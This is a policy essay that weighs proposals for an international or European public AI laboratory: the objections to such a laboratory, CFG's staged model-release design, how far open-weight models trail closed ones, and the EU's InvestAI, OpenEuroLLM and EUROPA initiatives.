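In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under international control, but the plan failed. Brundage admits that a CERN for AI might fail too, but sees some differences. AI began in private companies rather than in a weapons programme. The supply of advanced chips also depends on very few firms, including the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of a machine needed to produce them, so a coalition that included the right countries could put real pressure on those outside. That advantage may not last, because China is building its own supply chain.

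### Objections and replies

**A few people would have too much power.** Bengio, who wants guarded laboratories, raises this objection himself. If only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, whoever controls those laboratories could threaten democracy. *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) still lists concentrated power as one of three kinds of catastrophic risk. He proposes several independent laboratories, with rules against using their AI for military or economic dominance. This would weaken security, because each extra laboratory is another place from which the weights could be stolen.

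Brundage would keep the technology in one project but spread the decisions among many people. The public could help set the rules for the AI's behaviour, many parties would have to approve the riskiest choices, and people chosen at random could make some of them. He compares this to electricity companies, which must serve everyone even though they often have a monopoly. But an electricity company can't use its product to overpower the regulator. Voting would also give little protection if the host country sent soldiers to seize the computers. The guarded designs look weakest on this objection, and MAGIC, with one site and a legal monopoly, looks weaker than Bengio's network.

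**Safety research would slow down.** Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress than one central institution. They suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. Ho and colleagues worry that their AI Safety Project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building the most advanced systems. They suggest letting researchers hold posts at both the project and a company.

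Brundage replies that talent is already badly spread. Today the best security engineer or safety researcher helps only one company, which may not have the most capable model. A project far ahead of its rivals would also have time to pause when it found a problem. This is a good argument for pooling people, but pooling them doesn't require banning work elsewhere. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stop outside researchers from training most of the models that now matter.

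**Outsiders could not check the work.** This objection seems especially strong against MAGIC, whose scientists could be jailed for speaking about classified problems. The laboratories Bengio proposes would at least check one another. Brundage wants to let outside scientists study the models on site or through specially designed interfaces. Ho and colleagues think this could work for much research, since even researchers who need a model's weights may not need those of the newest models. These replies are reasonable, provided the facility's managers don't invite only sympathetic scientists.

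**It would speed up the race.** Countries outside a secret project may assume the worst and hurry to catch up. Brundage argues for a public effort on security partly for that reason. He suggests that members join gradually. One company might contribute 1% of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3%, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Governments could also make promises that bind them only after enough others have signed.

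This might build trust among countries that already want to cooperate. It's less clear how it would address China, a question Brundage calls critical and says the project can't postpone for long. He also expects AI progress to accelerate once members pool their computers and technical secrets. If China stayed out, the project could end up as a faster competitor to it.

**Inspections matter more than a joint laboratory.** Some critics accept the dangers but think the world lacks enforcement rather than research. They would first set limits that no developer may cross, then create an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes. Ho and colleagues warn that states often struggle to agree on inspections. Negotiators reached agreement with difficulty for chemical weapons and failed for biological ones. AI may be somewhat easier to inspect while advanced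 training needs large data centres, which are hard to hide.

The critics seem to be right about the Island and MAGIC. Both depend on a worldwide ban, which only honest countries would obey if nobody checked. Inspectors could enforce a limit on training without a joint laboratory, though a laboratory could give countries a reason to accept inspections by offering them access to its technology in return. Inspectors would also need to know what to look for. Blair and Hague argue that scientists understand AI so poorly that regulating it is a research problem, so they want Sentinel to become the "brain" of an international regulator. That role would require a well-guarded laboratory with access to the leading models, but not a monopoly on building them.

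## Deciding release model by model, and what the EU has built

By default, LAION would publish its models, while MAGIC would keep its own secured. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has designed a European laboratory that would decide model by model, publishing harmless ones and keeping control of dangerous ones.

In CFG's 2024 report, Juijn and colleagues estimate that a CERN for AI would cost €30–35 billion over three years. About €13 billion would buy 200,000 NVIDIA GB200 superchips, each containing two AI chips. Another €6.5 billion would go to buildings and cooling, and €4.5 billion would pay 3,000 staff an average of €500,000 a year. LAION had asked for a quarter as many AI chips, and its founder estimated that its machine would cost at most $5 billion. Juijn and colleagues argue that a cheaper laboratory would be a riskier investment because few people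 would use a second-rate model.

### Three ways to release a model

CFG would divide the laboratory into two security tiers. Most research would take place in the lower tier, at RAND's security levels 1 and 2, where outside companies could take part. The upper tier, at levels 3 and 4, would hold any model whose capabilities passed a danger threshold, along with sensitive work such as automated cyber defence.

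*Building CERN for AI*, the follow-up report by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), adds three ways of sharing the most advanced models. The laboratory would start by publishing the weights. Once its models became too risky for that, it would license the weights to vetted firms, which would help pay for the research and sell services built on the models. If a model raised extreme security concerns, the laboratory would keep the weights and host the model as a service itself.

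Two boards would share the decision. A Scaling and Deployment Board of independent experts, outside the director's authority, would recommend how widely to share a model. A Member Representative Board, with one political delegate from each country and perhaps one from the European Commission, would approve or reject the important recommendations. Countries that paid more could have more votes, unlike at CERN.

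Suppose the laboratory wants a model that finds security holes in software. A programme director spends three months refining the plan and defending it in front of outside experts. The laboratory's leaders expect sensitive results, so they put the programme in the upper tier, where an in-house team trains the model. In tests, the model finds serious flaws in widely used software, which puts it over the laboratory's threshold for cyberattack. The experts recommend hosted access, and the member states agree. Hospitals and banks can then send in their code for checking, while the laboratory watches for customers who seem to be checking code that isn't their own.

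A year later, software makers have patched most of those flaws and several companies sell similar models. The experts might now recommend licensing the weights to a few security firms. Once people can download other models that do the same job, the laboratory might publish its own. Petropoulos and colleagues apply the stages to successive, stronger models and don't discuss making a model more open as it ages. But the same reasoning should apply there too, because a model's danger depends partly on what else is available.

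In this design, the leaders choose a security tier before training begins, so they have to guess what the model will be able to do. If they guess too low, a dangerous model will have only modest protection until someone tests it. Starting every large training run in the upper tier and moving the model down afterwards would be safer, but it would shut out many of the collaborators CFG wants to attract.

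*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), another CFG paper, applies the idea to all developers. Most models could stay open. For a riskier model with clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as UK Biobank shares health data with approved scientists. Others could experiment in a "sandbox", where they can work with a model without receiving its weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these arrangements, which would leave most of the world without access to those models.

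Their restricted downloads would go to researchers, whereas the 2025 blueprint would license weights to paying firms. A public laboratory could do both, but a contract is weak protection against misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it.

### Thresholds, tests and pressure on the board

Staged release only works if people can agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to share. This is difficult even within biology. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one from the US National Academies and one from RAND. Both found that current systems still needed a user with considerable scientific expertise. But RAND was much more alarmed. It looked mainly at general-purpose language models, while the National Academies looked mainly at specialised design tools.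 Thresholds based on the two reports could differ a lot.

Companies that set their own thresholds also reach different conclusions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's R1 model was available for download at the time, and Özcan and colleagues report that an updated version scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons, so the comparison is rough. Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry. A public laboratory would be more credible if it used thresholds set by someone else.

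The tests also need to match the kind of release. Testers can examine a model that will be hosted together with its filters and account checks. But if the weights will be published, they have to assume someone will strip out the safeguards and train the model further, so they should try this themselves and measure what the altered model can do. Because the release is permanent, they also have to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

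The boards will also come under pressure. Member states will have paid billions and will want visible results. Start-ups will want free weights, and larger firms will want licences that their competitors don't have. Petropoulos and colleagues warn that governments with too much influence over the laboratory's funding decisions might favour their own industries. Yet they propose giving those governments the final vote on major releases, possibly with more votes for the biggest contributors.

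The laboratory would also have a financial reason to keep its models closed. Publishing a model earns nothing directly, while licensing one brings in research funding, and Petropoulos and colleagues think hosted access could earn more than the research programmes cost. The laboratory might therefore make more money from models that the boards judge more dangerous. Juijn and colleagues say the laboratory would have to pay for itself if EU countries borrowed to build it. That would strengthen the incentive to keep models closed.

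CFG's main protections are expert members with staggered terms, independent audits and rules agreed in advance about what happens when a model crosses a threshold. These would help, but the experts only advise. Publishing their recommendation before the member states vote, without any dangerous details, would also help, because governments would then have to explain themselves if they overruled it.

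### How far open models trail closed ones

A board would also have to estimate each model's marginal risk. One rough way is to ask how far the new model is ahead of models anyone can already download.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind by the same measure.

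These figures depend partly on the date of measurement. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the leading open-weight model in that field, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

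So if a public laboratory had matched the best closed model in early December and published the weights, a model that capable would have been available to download about three months sooner. If it had also matched the best closed model at hacking, attackers might have gained that ability six or seven months sooner. A model no better than Kimi would have given them very little.

Supporters of open release can take the gap as evidence that secrecy achieves little. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months and argues that open models have caught up on capability and price. If a public laboratory kept a model secret, someone else would probably publish an equivalent one within half a year, and the public would miss the benefits until then.

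Supporters of guarded models value those months. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit the time between when a security fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. The model turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Delaying such attacks by even a few weeks can let many people install the update first.

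Lee's result shows that a downloadable model can already do serious damage, so publishing another with the same abilities would add little risk. But it also suggests that publishing a model half a year ahead of it could be dangerous. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the cyber risks of open models after "Black October", a wave of critical software vulnerabilities in October 2026. Lambert describes this as when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. This doesn't show that open models were the cause, since people can also use hosted models to look for vulnerabilities.

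If a board judges each model only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already public, it can approve a long series of releases that each add little risk but together help attackers a great deal. A fixed danger threshold would prevent this, but the laboratory might then have to withhold models weaker than those companies were already giving away. The board probably needs both, with the fixed threshold as a reason to pause a release and review it more closely.

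The narrow gap also weakens the case for spending €30 billion. Juijn and colleagues wrote in 2024 that if companies' open models could compete at the frontier, it would make less sense for the laboratory to build all its own models from scratch. They argued that it should then spend more of its money on making existing open models safer and more useful, and on neglected lines of research. With open models three months behind, that condition is more or less met, although this could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights.

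### What the EU has paid for

In her 2024 programme for a second term as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised "a European AI Research Council where we can pool all of our resources". Since then, the EU has mostly built computing infrastructure and run competitions for its use.

The largest plan is InvestAI, which von der Leyen announced at a summit in Paris in February 2025. It aimed to mobilise €200 billion of public and private investment, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are data centres with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The Commission planned several, each with about as many chips as LAION wanted for its whole facility. LAION's facility was meant to produce open models, but the Commission presented the gigafactories as shared infrastructure for scientists and companies, and did not announce a requirement to publish the models trained there.

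OpenEuroLLM is much closer to LAION's idea of openness and much smaller. It began in 2025 with a budget of about €37 million, roughly a thousandth of what CFG's laboratory would cost. More than half of the budget comes from the EU. OpenEuroLLM defines "truly open" as including the data, documentation, and training and testing code. Its Prelude 9B model mostly meets that standard, though the team has yet to release the data from the final phase of training. The model has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, and the team has also published its training logs and intermediate versions.

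According to OpenEuroLLM's announcement, the team trained Prelude on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each weight and token:

6 × (9 × 10^9 weights) × (10^13 tokens) ≈ 5 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4, and half the limit above which MAGIC would ban training. Prelude has no safety training and doesn't refuse requests, and the team warns against using it as a chatbot without further work. A frontier model without safety training would be alarming, but a model of Prelude's size probably adds almost no risk, because people can already download far more capable ones.

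The EU has also made open release a condition of some prizes. Winners of an earlier contest, the Large AI Grand Challenge, trained models of at least 30 billion weights on European supercomputers. The terms were fairly loose, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, since teams had to either release their models for non-commercial use or just publish their research findings.

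The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the Commission launched in February 2026, is larger and stricter. It asked for a model with at least 400 billion weights. The winner would get up to 2.5% of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputer network, for one year (European Commission's *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). The terms include open weights and architecture, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"*. They also require a private company to lead the project, whereas CERN is a public body.

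In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). Two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation are also members. *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports, gives a planned size of about 500 billion weights and a 2027 release date. Domyn released a much smaller model, Domyn Edge, in October. Its chief executive, Uljan Sharka, thinks that European AI needs more investment and that European companies must be persuaded to use it.

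The prize is modest for a frontier model. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in EuroHPC's supercomputers in 2024, and 2.5% of that is 800. On the same assumptions about chip speed as for LAION's machine, a year's work comes to:

800 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^25 FLOP

This is roughly the amount of computation OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023. LAION's facility could have done it in three days. Many of the chips in that count were older and slower than this estimate assumes, but EuroHPC has since added faster machines, so EUROPA may get a few times more. Either way, it will have far less computing power than the leading companies.

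EUROPA could still train a model with 500 billion weights. The contest called for modular designs such as "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text, so training takes much less computation. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to whether the model will be near the frontier.

The Commission effectively decided on open release before anyone had built or tested the model, which is the opposite of CFG's approach. The risk is probably small if EUROPA is less capable than the best open models when it is released, but a stronger model could cause difficulties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risk even if the model is open. EUROPA could end up close to that threshold. The contest requires both open weights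 and compliance with the Act, and these requirements would conflict if testing showed that the model was dangerous.

### Is any of this a CERN for AI?

Von der Leyen said in Paris that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI", and the Commission has called its initiatives, including the gigafactories, "akin to a CERN for AI". The Commission bases the comparison on sharing, because scientists and smaller companies would get to use machines they could never afford alone. The comparison has some merit, since physicists share CERN's collider for the same reason.

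Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of Cairne (formerly CLAIRE), accuse the Commission of playing with words. They identify six attributes behind CERN's success and find no "CERN model" in any of the Commission's initiatives. They don't discuss EUROPA or CFG's design, but neither would have all six attributes.

| Attribute of CERN | EUROPA | CFG's design |
|---|---|---|
| An international treaty | No, a competition prize | No, a partnership under existing EU law |
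| Independence from industry and from any single government, with only public funding | No, a company leads it | Partly, but companies could help to pay |
| A scientific and a political delegate from each country | No | Political delegates, with experts as advisers |
| Large, stable, long-term funding | One year of computing time | €30–35 billion for the first three years |
| One physical centre | No, partners share existing supercomputers | One main research hub and up to five computing sites |
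| Scientists from all member states who come for a time and then return home | The contest did not ask for this | Partly, through partner institutions across Europe |

Hoos and Irgens seem right about the institution, since a one-year allocation of computing time cannot do what a treaty has done for CERN over seventy years. But none of their six attributes concerns the release of results, so a laboratory could have all six and still keep every model closed. EUROPA has almost none of them and has promised to publish its weights.
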